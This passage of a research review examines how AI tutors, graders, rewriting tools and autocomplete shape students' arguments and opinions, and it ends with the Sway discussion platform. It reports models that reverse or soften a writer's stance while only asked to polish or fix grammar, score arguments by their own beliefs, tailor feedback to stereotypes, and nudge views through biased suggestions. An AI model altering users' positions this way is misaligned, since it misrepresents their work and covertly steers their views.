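A brief search found no adequate experiment comparing how people's opinions change after discussing a contested question with an AI that only asks questions, one that informs or one that argues, though one may exist. Such an experiment would randomly assign people to one of the three AIs and measure their opinions before and after the discussion. Song and colleagues did not include a questioning chatbot. Ekşi's Delft bachelor's thesis, *Can AI Make a "Thinking Partner" for Young Adults* (2026), made the comparison, but with 159 simulated personas, so it is no evidence about people.

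### Does a question leave more room to refuse?

Still, an open question seems to leave a learner freer than a statement does. If the tutor says that something else probably caused the fall in gun deaths, the student has to contradict the tutor to keep her view. If the tutor asks what else might have caused the fall, she can say that she can't think of anything, or name a cause and explain why it doesn't matter.

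A question with a hidden premise seems to leave a learner less room to disagree than a plain statement does. A student who reads "The law saved many lives" can see a claim and ask for the evidence. If she reads "Why did the law save so many lives?", she first has to notice the claim and then refuse the question. Chan and colleagues' witnesses had this problem, since they were thinking about a camera when the false detail was the car. Their experiment had no group that heard the false detail as a statement, however, so it can't show which is worse. The difference is a good reason to treat questions that assume a premise as a separate technique, as Frantzi and colleagues did in their voice experiment.

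Refusing also takes some courage. The slave in the *Meno* was answering a famous man in front of his owner, and Stone notes that he had to look Socrates in the eyes. A student has less to fear from a program, but if the program requires her to name a weakness in her essay before she can continue, she can't really answer that she sees none.

Even a learner who feels free to disagree can only reject the objections the tutor raises. The student who fell from 60% to 42% could have rejected any of the four objections, but the tutor never raised two further objections to leaving the laws alone, so she had no chance to consider them. To protect herself, she would have had to notice that one side was being challenged less and ask the missing questions herself. Experienced debaters do this habitually, but a beginner is taking the lesson because she can't do it yet.

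## Does feedback on a learner's writing favour one side?

Besides asking questions, many AI tutors score a student's draft, rewrite it or suggest how a sentence should continue. Each can favour one side of an issue even if the tutor never states a view. Most of the research on scoring and rewriting used ordinary models. The experiments on suggested words used models that researchers had deliberately biased, so they show possible effects rather than typical ones.

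### Scoring an argument

A score in a lesson on argument should measure how well the student argued. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can judge the quality of an argument separately from whether they agree with it. They assembled 27,756 arguments on 1,263 claims, with matched arguments for opposing positions. The claims included matters of opinion, misinformation and harmful claims. Fifteen models rated how persuasive the arguments were, from 1 to 7.

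The simplest test used bare assertions, single sentences with no support. One model gave a score of 1 to "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" and 6 to the same sentence with "cannot" in place of "can". People gave both sentences 1, since neither offers a reason. All fifteen models showed this bias. On harmful claims, the average gap was 0.78 points for a small Qwen model, 1.57 for GPT-4o mini and 2.56 for Aya Expanse. The largest gap in the study was 3.4. A bare assertion that a model agreed with could score 6 or 7, while a well-made argument against it scored 1 or 2.

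Zahraei and colleagues tried four versions of the request, including one that told the model to judge rhetoric whether or not it agreed. None removed the gap on harmful claims or misinformation, and telling the model to set its own view aside widened the gap in 35% to 43% of conditions.

Zahraei and colleagues read the explanations that models gave for scoring bare assertions at 5 or more out of 7. In 88% of these cases, the explanation mentioned the lack of evidence despite the high score. A student who reads "lacks supporting evidence" next to a 6 might reasonably conclude that evidence doesn't matter much.

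To find out where the bias comes from, Zahraei and colleagues followed Tulu 3, an open model, through its post-training. The gap on misinformation was 2.44 points after training on example answers. It rose to 3.29 after direct preference optimization, which gives the model pairs of replies and makes it more likely to produce the preferred one. It was 3.14 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. About three-quarters of the gap was therefore present before preference optimization, which the researchers call the critical stage for amplifying the bias. They suspect the training data more than the method.

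Favouring one side can reasonably be defended here, because bleach doesn't cure COVID-19. Many teachers would mark down an essay with a false conclusion, however well the student wrote it. This defence doesn't apply to contested questions, so it matters whether models also favour the side that matches their own answers there.

Zahraei and colleagues tested this with an invented person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, about whom nothing is true or false. They trained the model OLMo 3 on 1,002 documents praising him. The score it gave "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and the score it gave one strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on criticism had the opposite effect. These were the largest changes, and the average changes were between about 1 and 1.7 points. The training was also extreme, since the model went through the praise 40 times and the criticism 500 times. The experiment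 shows that a learned belief can distort scores, but not how much an ordinary model's leanings would distort the score of an essay on gun laws.

The bias also appeared in tasks closer to schoolwork. Models scored well-written essays with the same structure but different conclusions, and judged debates in which both speakers used the same structure. The table gives the results for harmful claims, in points.

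| Model | Gap on bare assertions | Gap on well-written essays | Gap in debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.86 | 3.40 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.57 | 2.76 | 2.05 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.68 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

These four models look similar on bare assertions but very different on essays, so a school should test a tutor on the kind of work the tutor will mark. The wording of the request matters too. OLMo's gap rose from 0.36 to 2.86 when the researchers asked it to explain its debate scores. Most of the models in the study are small or old, but the much larger DeepSeek V3.2 had a gap of 2.51 on harmful bare assertions.

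Suppose a tutor adds one point to every essay in favour of stricter gun laws and lets students move on when they reach 5. Two students hand in essays that deserve a 4. The one who supports stricter laws gets a 5 and moves on, while the one who opposes them gets a 4 and has to revise. He can earn the extra point by finding better evidence, or by changing sides without improving the essay. After a few topics, a student who cares about marks could work out which conclusions score well without the tutor giving him a reason to believe them.

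The same tutor would also teach less to students who argue the side it favours. The student on that side goes on to the next lesson with a weak argument, while her classmate has to improve his. Nobody seems to have tested whether students respond to biased scores in either of these ways.

### Rewriting a draft

A student who gets a low score may ask the tutor to improve her paragraph. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep the writer's position when they improve a text. They gave models human-written social media posts and one-sentence arguments on 13 contested topics, and asked them to polish the posts or turn the arguments into posts while "keeping the user's voice and meaning".

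They tested nine models: two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, plus Ministral 3, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5.6 Luna. Automatic classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Some rewrites crossed the midpoint, turning a text against something into one in favour of it, or the reverse. The table shows how often this happened with each model, from least to most affected.

| Topic | "Against" became "in favour" | "In favour" became "against" |
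|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 15–37% | 0–3% |
| Feminism | 17–61% | 0–4% |
| Marijuana legalization | 15–33% | 1–2% |
| Death penalty | 0–2% | 11–23% |
| Atheism | 1–4% | 2–19% |
| Cloning | 4–8% | 3–6% |

When rewriting arguments about gun control, all nine models reversed far more arguments against it than for it. GPT-5.6 Luna, the only model not openly available to download, reversed 21% of the arguments against gun control and less than 1% of those in favour. Most students would notice if their paragraph changed sides, so Tsirtsis and colleagues left reversals out of their main analysis. The remaining rewrites still tended to shift in the same direction as the reversals. This shift is harder for a student to notice because her paragraph still supports her side, only less firmly.

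The classifiers are the weakest part of the study. They classified only 83% of the human-written texts on gun control correctly, so some apparent reversals are probably misreadings. But random mistakes would produce reversals in both directions, and almost all of the reversals went in one direction. The researchers say that human readers would be a useful check.

Political leaning may not be the whole explanation either. One post mocked a report of melting ice as "SO ALARMING" and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral turned it into a sincere warning with a hashtag calling for climate action, but it may have failed to detect the sarcasm. Making a post more polite could have a similar effect if one side's posts tend to be ruder. Whatever the cause, the position in the student's paragraph has still changed.

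A teacher could not reliably predict these shifts by asking the tutor for its opinion. Across models and topics, the opinions models expressed correlated only moderately with the direction of their edits (0.41, where 1 is a perfect correlation). For example, the models tended to be positive about atheism when asked, but their edits made posts less favourable to it.

A single instruction can also create a bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated a feature on the social network X that has the model Grok explain posts, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Most of the points it made about pro-life posts supported the post, compared with 35% of its points about pro-choice posts. They removed X's four guidelines one at a time and traced the difference to a line about "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". An instruction to challenge common assumptions would look harmless in a tutor's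 system prompt, and a school might ask for one.

#### From one edit to public opinion

Tsirtsis and colleagues also estimated what such edits might do to a whole network of people. This part is a simulation, and nobody's real opinion changed in it. In each round, everyone's opinion becomes a mixture of the opinion they started with and the opinions their contacts seem to hold after the AI has edited their posts. In the simplest version, where everyone uses the AI and is equally stubborn, and influence is evenly balanced, the final shift in average opinion is the shift from a single edit multiplied by

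(1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Here λ is the weight people give to their own starting opinion, and m is how much of a writer's position remains after the edit. If λ is 0.3 and m is 0.8, the multiplier is 0.7 ÷ 0.44, or about 1.6, so edits that move posts by 5 points on a 100-point scale eventually move average opinion by 8. If λ is 0.7, the multiplier is about 0.4 and opinion moves by only 2 points. In simulations that used the connections between real Twitter users, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the original one. A shift that large depends on people giving little weight to their starting opinions and taking each other's edited posts at face value.

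#### What writers accept

The writers in that study never saw the rewritten posts, so it can't show how many of the changes people would have caught. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version based on the person's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full paragraph. The writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, and they preferred it to their own 63% of the time.

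Readers who didn't know that AI was involved rated the writers as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on 100-point scales, when they read the AI's version. The distortions were smaller but remained when the model worked from the writer's full paragraph. A student who is 60% sure about gun laws might therefore hand in a paragraph that sounds surer, and then have to defend it in class. This would push the student toward a more fixed view, though Röttger and colleagues measured how readers saw the writers, not whether the writers' opinions changed.

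Most writers said they would not want AI to make them seem more extreme, but warning them that it tends to do so did not make them edit more or prefer the AI's version less often. A 113-word instruction telling the model to preserve the writer's stance did not reliably help. The extra extremity fell from 7.4 points to 3.4 when the model generated several versions and a second model, trained on readers' ratings, chose the one closest to the writer's own stance. However, the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's version also fell, from 59% to 49%.

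Students might also accept too readily the rephrasings that Sway, the discussion platform, offers them while they talk to each other.

### Suggesting the next words

Autocomplete suggests words while a student is still deciding what to say, whereas a rewriting tool changes what she has already written. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published the first large experiment on how autocomplete affects opinions. They asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant biased for or against it. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

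Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how this happens. They gave 19 people a similarly biased assistant, then replayed each session and asked the writers what they had been thinking. Suggestions appeared after a writer paused for a second or two, often the time when writers plan their next sentence. One person said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

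The writers then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion, which is much easier than thinking of their own point. Many accepted anything that didn't contradict them. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because "they weren't wrong". This steering by selection gives the essay a different balance from the one the writer intended. The writers still felt in control because they could always delete what they had accepted.

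Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even after the analysis accounted for text they had accepted directly. Some of this link probably exists because autocomplete continues what the writer has already typed, so someone who starts a sentence about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness.

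In March 2026, Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues published a larger pair of experiments in the journal *Science Advances*, with more than 2,500 people and more political questions. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Someone who typed "In my view" about the death penalty might see a suggestion that it should be illegal because it violates the US constitution.

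On a scale from 1 to 5, people with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people without it. Even those who accepted none of its suggestions moved closer, so deleting or ignoring the suggestions was not enough to protect them. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the suggestions also had more effect than the same arguments presented as a list. An argument seems to be more persuasive when it appears in the middle of a sentence the person is writing.

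Almost half a point on that scale is roughly 11 or 12 points out of 100, close to the 13 points Hackenburg's chatbot achieved in open attempts to persuade people. The topics and participants differed too much for an exact comparison.

Warning people did not stop their attitudes from shifting. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. A warning doesn't supply the arguments that the assistant left out or stop its suggestions from appearing. A notice on a tutor's page that AI can be biased is therefore unlikely to protect students. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his own thoughts before he asks AI for help, which resembles the rule that a learner should state her claim first.

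All of these autocomplete experiments used assistants with a deliberate bias, usually a strong one, so they provide little evidence of how far ordinary autocomplete would shift anyone's views. An ordinary assistant might suggest points on both sides or lean only slightly. To find out, researchers would need to compare ordinary autocomplete with no autocomplete, as they have done with ordinary chatbots.

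### When feedback depends on who the student is

So far, the tutor has had only the student's writing. Many schools also hold records of students' backgrounds and needs, which a tutor could use to personalize its comments. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) tested how this information affects feedback from four ordinary models from OpenAI and Meta. They asked for feedback several times on each of 600 persuasive essays by 13- and 14-year-olds, changing only a sentence that described the student as, for example, Black, female, unmotivated or still learning English.

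The models commented differently on the same essays depending on how the sentence described the student. When it described the student as learning English, they wrote more about spelling and grammar and less about evidence, reasoning and counterarguments. Words typical of this kind of feedback rose from 4.9% to 8.7% of the relevant words in the comments. Hispanic and Asian students also got more advice on formal English and less on counterarguments than white students. Comments for Black students had more praise, including the word "powerful", and fewer mentions of claims and evidence.

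Uneven feedback in a lesson on argument gives some students less practice at answering objections. If two students hand in the same weak paragraph on gun laws and the tutor questions the evidence in one but corrects the spelling in the other, only the first student has a reason to reconsider her view. The second may stay just as sure of hers because nobody has challenged it.

Some of the comments also suggested what the student should argue. One essay question was whether a school should require community service. When told that a student was Asian, a model suggested drawing on "this cultural perspective" to argue that the requirement would take time away from studying. When told that a student was a girl, a model suggested adding that volunteering could benefit "girls like us". These suggestions support opposite sides, but both seem to be based on a stereotype about the student rather than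 on anything the student had written.

These are two comments among thousands, and Tan and colleagues counted words but didn't measure which side the comments favoured. Their models are also a few generations old. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the models were given only a name associated with a particular race or gender. The results are still a good reason to give a tutor information about a student's background only when the tutor needs it. To find out whether a tutor gives different students different arguments, a researcher would have to submit the same essay with several descriptions of the student and record which side each comment supports.

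## Do learners who use AI end up with the same arguments and views?

Uneven feedback gives some students less practice than others, but if a whole class gets the same feedback, thirty students who started with different reasons may all finish with the same few. Essays can become alike in four ways, any of which can happen without the others.

| What grows alike | What a teacher might see in thirty essays on gun laws | How researchers measure it |
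|---|---|---|
| Wording | The same phrases and favourite words | Counting shared words or phrases |
| Structure | A claim, two reasons, an objection and a reply, always in that order | Scoring features such as cohesion and seeing how widely the scores vary |
| Reasons | Everyone cites the neighbouring country and nobody mentions the farm | Listing the points in each essay and comparing the lists |
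| Conclusions | Nearly every essay takes the same side, or none | Sorting essays by position, or asking students what they think |

Wording is the easiest thing to count, but the counts can be misleading. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) describes research by Mak and Walasek on eight words linked to ChatGPT, including "delve" and "pivotal". Students used these words much more in 2024 than in 2023, then less in 2025, possibly because they were hiding their use of AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) covers 44 years of papers from a computing conference. The share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper rose by about a tenth in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and fell back in 2026, when authors probably used such tools most.

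### How a computer compares meanings

Two students can give the same reason in different words. To detect this, researchers use text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and depends on the angle between the arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

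Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers with no simple meaning, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the first number reflects how much an essay says about safety and the second how much it says about freedom. One student's essay is (3, 1) and another's is (1, 3). Their similarity is

(3 × 1 + 1 × 3) ÷ (√10 × √10) = 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6

Now suppose a tutor gets both students to add the same paragraph, which adds 2 to each number. The essays become (5, 3) and (3, 5), and their similarity rises to 30 ÷ 34, or about 0.88, even though neither student has dropped anything. The straight-line distance between the two points hasn't changed, so a researcher who measured distance instead would report no homogenization.

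Embeddings also don't reliably show whether two texts express the same view. "The law saved lives" and "The law did not save lives" can have similar embeddings because they share a topic and most of their words. According to *More Is Not More* (2026), a study of simulated opinions, differences between embeddings can reflect framing or supporting detail as well as opinion.

The error can also hide similarity. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, had a model write short stories and revise them twice. Measured variety rose slightly with revision, but the model had mostly paraphrased, and the plots barely changed. Two supposedly separate stories both had a researcher who treated a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter. A class could likewise word one argument about gun laws in thirty ways and seem to have made varied arguments.

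### Better essays with a more uniform structure

Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, compared 6,875 essays on car-free cities or the American electoral college. Students wrote 1,375 of them without AI, and GPT-5-mini wrote another 1,375 from the same instructions. GPT-5-mini produced the rest, the "joint" essays, by rewriting each student's essay three times. It was asked once to "improve" the essay, once to strengthen its argument and add counterarguments, and once to rewrite it "in your own way".

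A larger model, GPT-5, scored every essay for quality and five structural features. Quality rose from 2.7 out of 6 to between 4.2 and 4.7. To test whether rewriting made the essays more alike, the researchers compared the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) before and after.

| Feature | "Improve" | Strengthen the argument | "In your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 78% less variance | 68% less | 69% less |
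| Originality of structure | 36% less | 29% less | 52% less |
| Depth of argument | 47% less | 89% more | 52% less |
| Range of perspectives | 30% more | 4% more | 46% more |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | 36% more | 41% more | 31% more |

Much of the lost variety in cohesion came from improving weak essays. After the request to "improve", the least cohesive third rose from 2.1 to 4.1 out of 5, while the most cohesive third rose from 3.5 to 4.1. Few teachers would object to that, but the drop in originality is less welcome. The average originality score of the 34 most unusual essays fell from 2.9 to 2.1.

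Inoshita and colleagues emphasize their result on depth most. On both topics, the same model made essays more alike in depth after two of the three requests and less alike after the third. They conclude that homogenization depends on how people use AI, and that students should learn to give specific instructions. But the requests differed in more than specificity. Only one asked for a stronger argument, and the essays it produced were nearly twice as long as those from the other two.

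A wider spread of scores doesn't necessarily show that students thought for themselves, either. The essays that GPT-5-mini wrote alone varied more in depth and range of perspectives than the students' essays did. The scores also measure how many perspectives an essay covers, not which ones. If the model had added the same counterargument about small states to every essay on the electoral college, the perspective scores would have gone up and the table would not have shown the repetition.

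No students took part in the rewriting. Students would have rejected some of the changes or kept asking for more, so the joint essays show what one model does to a draft when nobody checks its work.

### Essays that all move the same way

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 American adults to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of the 55 either didn't use it or used it only for information or advice, and the rest had it write much of the essay.

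The share of essays that were neutral was 69% higher among heavy AI users than among people who wrote without AI. On a map of the essays' embeddings, heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster away from everyone else's, while light users' essays were spread out much like those written without AI. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them.

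Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the neutral essays failed to express the writers' real opinions. That is plausible, but their questionnaires covered AI, creativity and voice, not money. Participants also chose how heavily to use the model. Someone with no strong view on money and happiness may be more likely both to let a chatbot write the essay and to accept a neutral one. The random assignment can't rule this out, because it determined only who was allowed to use the model.

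A second part of the study avoids this problem. It uses essays on self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021 and revised after receiving comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The students made small revisions that changed their essays in different ways. The models made larger revisions, and nearly all of these moved the embeddings in the same direction, even when the models were asked only to correct the grammar.

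The models also replaced far more words than students did. On a scale where 0 means identical word use, students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which made the mildest changes of the three models, averaged 0.48 when asked for a general revision. All three cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, which removed much of the personal experience from the essays.

Some edits changed the argument. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to fix the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed her reason, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but kept her conclusion and deleted "perhaps".

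The researchers say the edits pushed essays towards support for self-driving cars, but they give examples rather than a count of how many essays changed sides. Essays can also move in the same direction without becoming more alike, as in the example with two numbers, where both essays moved by the same amount and stayed the same distance apart. The study is strong evidence that models change what students have written. Its evidence that the essays ended up closer together is somewhat weaker, because much of it comes from two-dimensional maps that can distort distances.

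### One assistant or two

A tutor that comments on students' drafts may narrow the range of reasons a class gives less than a model that rewrites the drafts. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that gave feedback of at most 50 words at a time and were instructed to offer suggestions rather than solutions. Each participant had five minutes to write an argumentative piece and five to write a creative one. Some worked alone, some had one general assistant (GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6), and others had both models, each with its own role. For the argumentative piece, one model raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence.

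The researchers recruited 419 people but could use the work of only 247, probably because many of the others were automated accounts. They used a model to pick out three to five key points from each piece, then calculated how similar those points were across writers.

| | No AI | One general assistant | Two assistants with different roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of key points | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.737 |
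| Quality compared with no AI (5-point scale) | – | +0.33 | +0.23 |

People who used one AI assistant had statistically reliably more similar ideas than people without AI. Those who used two assistants showed no statistically reliable increase in similarity. Kumar and colleagues conclude that two assistants preserved more variety than one, but the difference between those two groups could still be due to chance. If it is real, it is unclear whether the second model or the separate roles caused it, because the two-assistant setup had both. Using two assistants also left more people feeling overwhelmed or confused.

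These differences are all small, and it is hard to say what 0.013 on this scale would mean to a teacher. It might mean that a few students share one extra argument. The figures also combine the argumentative and creative pieces, so they don't show how much of the similarity was in people's arguments.

Another experiment found no such effect. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compares essays by students with and without access to AI. The essays by students with access contained detectable AI-written text but were hardly more alike, with similarity rising by 0.003 from a baseline of 0.788. A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, the difference was still close to zero. All the students had the same reading material, and their essays resembled it even more than they resembled each other. The shared reading may already have made the essays so alike that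 AI could hardly increase their similarity.

### Do people learn fewer arguments from a chatbot?

A search engine gives a student researching gun laws several pages to choose from, while a chatbot gives her one summary, so she might learn fewer arguments from the chatbot. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 194 people in *Search or Chat?*, a preregistered study, meaning they recorded their hypotheses and methods before collecting data.

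Each participant considered one of four proposals, such as banning bottled water or making students wear uniforms. They listed arguments for and against it, researched it with either a search engine or a chatbot running on GPT-5-mini, and then listed arguments again. The researchers predicted that chatbot users would gain fewer new arguments and would justify their own positions less critically.

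Neither hypothesis held. Chatbot users added an average of 2.77 new arguments, and search users added 2.58. Reasoning scores were 2.82 out of 4 for chatbot users and 2.85 for search users. Judging by the reported margins of error, chatbot users could have gained between about 0.4 fewer and 0.8 more arguments than search users, so a large disadvantage is unlikely. But chatbot users spent eight minutes on the task, compared with five and a half for search users.

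Yu and colleagues had planned to subtract the length of the first list from the length of the second, but most people didn't repeat their earlier arguments, so they counted new arguments instead. The change was sensible, but it created another problem. Some people would have thought of new arguments on a second attempt without any research, and the study had no group that made a second attempt without researching first. The topics were also familiar, so there may have been little left to learn about them.

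The result is even less informative about whether people learned the *same* arguments. If thirty students each learn three new arguments, the class might learn ninety different arguments or only three. Students using a search engine could read many different pages while students using a chatbot all got the same list, and the average number of arguments learned per student could still be identical. The study's data are online, so someone could check how much the new arguments overlapped.

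Attitudes changed about equally often with either tool. Roughly two-thirds of people kept the same view, about 17% held theirs more strongly, and most of the rest held theirs less strongly. These figures don't show whether supporters and opponents ended up closer together.

### When a class ought to agree

Students' essays can become more alike because the students have corrected their mistakes. Suppose half the class argues that a neighbouring country's gun law must have worked because deaths fell after it passed. The tutor helps them see that deaths may already have been falling, and this objection then appears in thirty essays. Every measure of shared reasons would show homogenization, although the class has learned to spot a bad argument.

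Conclusions can also converge for good reasons. When chatbot advice brought people's decisions closer together, or when students on Sway leave extreme positions, the smaller gap doesn't show whether they learned something or just followed along. *DeliberationBench* (2026) found that people's opinions after talking with six language models tended to shift in the same ways as those of people who took part in organised group deliberation. This is mildly reassuring, though a tutor could move a class in the same direction by worse means.

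A more direct test is to ask each student to defend the shared point without the tutor. *The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests* (2026) describes a lecturer who did something similar. After students handed in a critique of a paper, an AI examiner questioned them about their arguments and the paper. Students had to understand their critique whether or not AI had helped write it.

For the gun-law class, the teacher might wait a week and ask a student to explain in her own words why the fall in deaths proves so little. The teacher could then give a reply that the tutor never covered, such as that deaths fell fastest in the year after the law passed, because a student can memorize a defence as easily as an objection. Finally, without mentioning the earlier lesson, the teacher could describe a school where marks rose after it introduced uniforms. A student who understood the objection should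 see that it also applies here, while one who copied it probably won't.

A student who passes the test has learned the point, but the tutor may still have chosen unfairly which point to teach. To check this, the teacher needs a record of the reasons students gave before the lesson. If a student's reason was that he lives far from any police station, and he no longer mentions it, the teacher can ask him why. He might say that he found a flaw in his argument, or that the tutor never brought it up.

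### A tutor that leaves the writing to the student

Most of this evidence comes from tools that write or rewrite text. A tutor that supplies no text can't replace a student's words with its own or remove "I" from her sentences, so the findings on wording mostly don't apply to it. Its students' essays may still share a structure, but only because the students have learned to use that structure.

The findings on reasons are harder to dismiss. In the money experiment, light users of the model did not write more similar essays, which is encouraging, but they chose to use it lightly. The single assistant in Kumar's experiment was closer to a tutor, and its users' ideas did become slightly more similar. But it wasn't purely Socratic, since it gave a list of arguments to one person who asked for help organizing the benefits of following the news.

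An earlier experiment shows that withholding answers may not be enough to keep people's ideas from becoming alike. Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, asked 460 people to invent unusual uses for everyday objects such as a shoe or a tire. For three rounds, some saw ideas from GPT-4o, some saw only strategies for finding ideas, and some had no help. Everyone then tried a new object alone. Those who had seen strategies came up with ideas that were less original and more alike than those of people who had had no help. Seeing ready-made ideas had no reliable effect on originality or similarity.

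Inventing uses for a shoe is very different from arguing about gun laws, and people had only two minutes per object to read seven strategies and apply them. Still, a tutor that teaches every student the same method for finding objections might lead them to the same objections, even if it never suggests any itself.

Asking students for their own ideas first may help keep their arguments varied. In Li's experiment, stories that a person planned and AI completed scored 0.36 for variety, measured by average distance, compared with 0.19 for stories made entirely by AI and 0.53 for stories written entirely by people. When AI made the plan and a person wrote only the first draft, later AI revisions removed more of the variety, leaving a score of 0.28. If essays work the same way, what students choose to argue does more to keep a class's essays varied than how they word it.

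*Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes MAIKE, a tutor that leaves both choices to the student. It looks for weaknesses in the student's essay, generates eight questions about them and selects one to ask. It has instructions not to give answers, sample arguments or essay text. In a trial with 65 secondary-school pupils, about 40% improved their essay scores, whether they used MAIKE or an ordinary educational chatbot. However, MAIKE's users spent more of their conversations on ideas.

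Questions that start from a pupil's own essay should lead to more varied answers than a standard list of objections, but much depends on the wording. "What would someone who disagrees with you say?" lets each pupil come up with a different objection, while "What about criminals who get guns illegally?" gives them all the same one. Favero and colleagues compared essay scores and how pupils worked, but not how similar their arguments were. Listing the reasons in each pupil's first and last drafts would show whether the class used a wider range of arguments by the end or whether more pupils were just using the same ones.

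## What happened when students discussed contested issues with an AI facilitator?

A classmate who holds the opposite view can raise objections that a tutor would otherwise have to choose. Deanna Kuhn's pupils did this for each other in debates over computer chat. Sway, a free platform by Simon Cullen and Nicholas DiBella of Carnegie Mellon University, also pairs students who disagree, and adds a language model called Guide to every chat as a facilitator.

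Sway grew out of Cullen's course on "dangerous ideas", which covered topics such as abortion and gun rights. Cullen and DiBella explain in *Philosophers Develop AI-Based Teaching Tool to Promote Constructive Disagreement* that the course needed a teaching staff of 15 to reach a few hundred students a semester.

About 3,000 students had used Sway by September 2025, according to a Verge report quoted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Columbia's AI Solution* (2025). Heterodox Academy, which promotes viewpoint diversity in universities and helps develop the platform, now puts the figure at over 11,000 students at more than 100 institutions in its summary, *Sway*. Most of the results below come from the developers and their partners.

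### One discussion, from survey to quiz

Suppose the student with the gun-law essay takes a class that uses Sway. Her lecturer enters a statement, such as "Our country should tighten its gun laws", and sets a rough length for the chat. The student marks her position on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and Sway looks for a classmate who disagrees with her. If it can't find one, it may pair two students who are unsure, or pair two who agree and pick one at random to play devil's advocate with Guide's help.

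They chat by text, in one sitting or over several days. When she brings up the neighbouring country, Guide might ask how she knows that the law caused the fall in deaths. Cullen and DiBella designed Guide to ask hard questions, point out hidden assumptions and provide relevant facts without giving opinions. If the students disagree about a fact, they can ask Guide. Cullen told Teaching in Higher Ed that if one student asks for help with an argument, Guide should help and then offer suggestions to the other student too.

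Sway also checks each message before delivering it. If a student types that her partner doesn't care about dead children, it suggests a more polite way to make her point. In 2025 DiBella said that students could dismiss the suggestion and send the original, though Guide would then step in. Heterodox Academy has since described Sway as blocking personal attacks and insults.

Once the chat reaches the set length, Sway writes a quiz for each student about the other student's views and reasons. Students also fill in a survey, which includes a question about whether they changed their minds. The lecturer gets the quiz scores and an anonymized report on the class's opinions, but can't read the chats.

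That privacy seems to help students speak freely. In *Professor Dan Stone Encourages Healthy Disagreement at Bowdoin*, Jones reports that Stone, an economist, used Sway in a class of 22 at Bowdoin College. Of the students who participated, 91% said they felt comfortable voicing their genuine views, and none reported taking offence. But privacy also means that a lecturer who suspects Guide of asking one side harder questions can't read the chats to check. Cullen and DiBella can check, using anonymized chats from students who agree to share them.

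### Why extreme answers become milder

Heterodox Academy reports on more than 10,000 pairs of student opinions, recorded before and after a chat, across 1,630 topics. Among students who began at either end of the scale, 56% finished with a more moderate view, as did 51.5% on polarizing topics such as abortion and immigration. The share of students holding extreme positions fell by 23% after one 30-minute conversation.

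The 56% and the 23% are consistent if some students moved from moderate to extreme views. If the 23% is a relative fall, then for every 100 students with extreme views before the chat, there were 77 afterwards. Only 44 of the original 100 still held extreme views, so about 33 others must have adopted them. The summary mentions these students only indirectly, by saying that students were nearly five times more likely to moderate an extreme view than to harden a moderate one.

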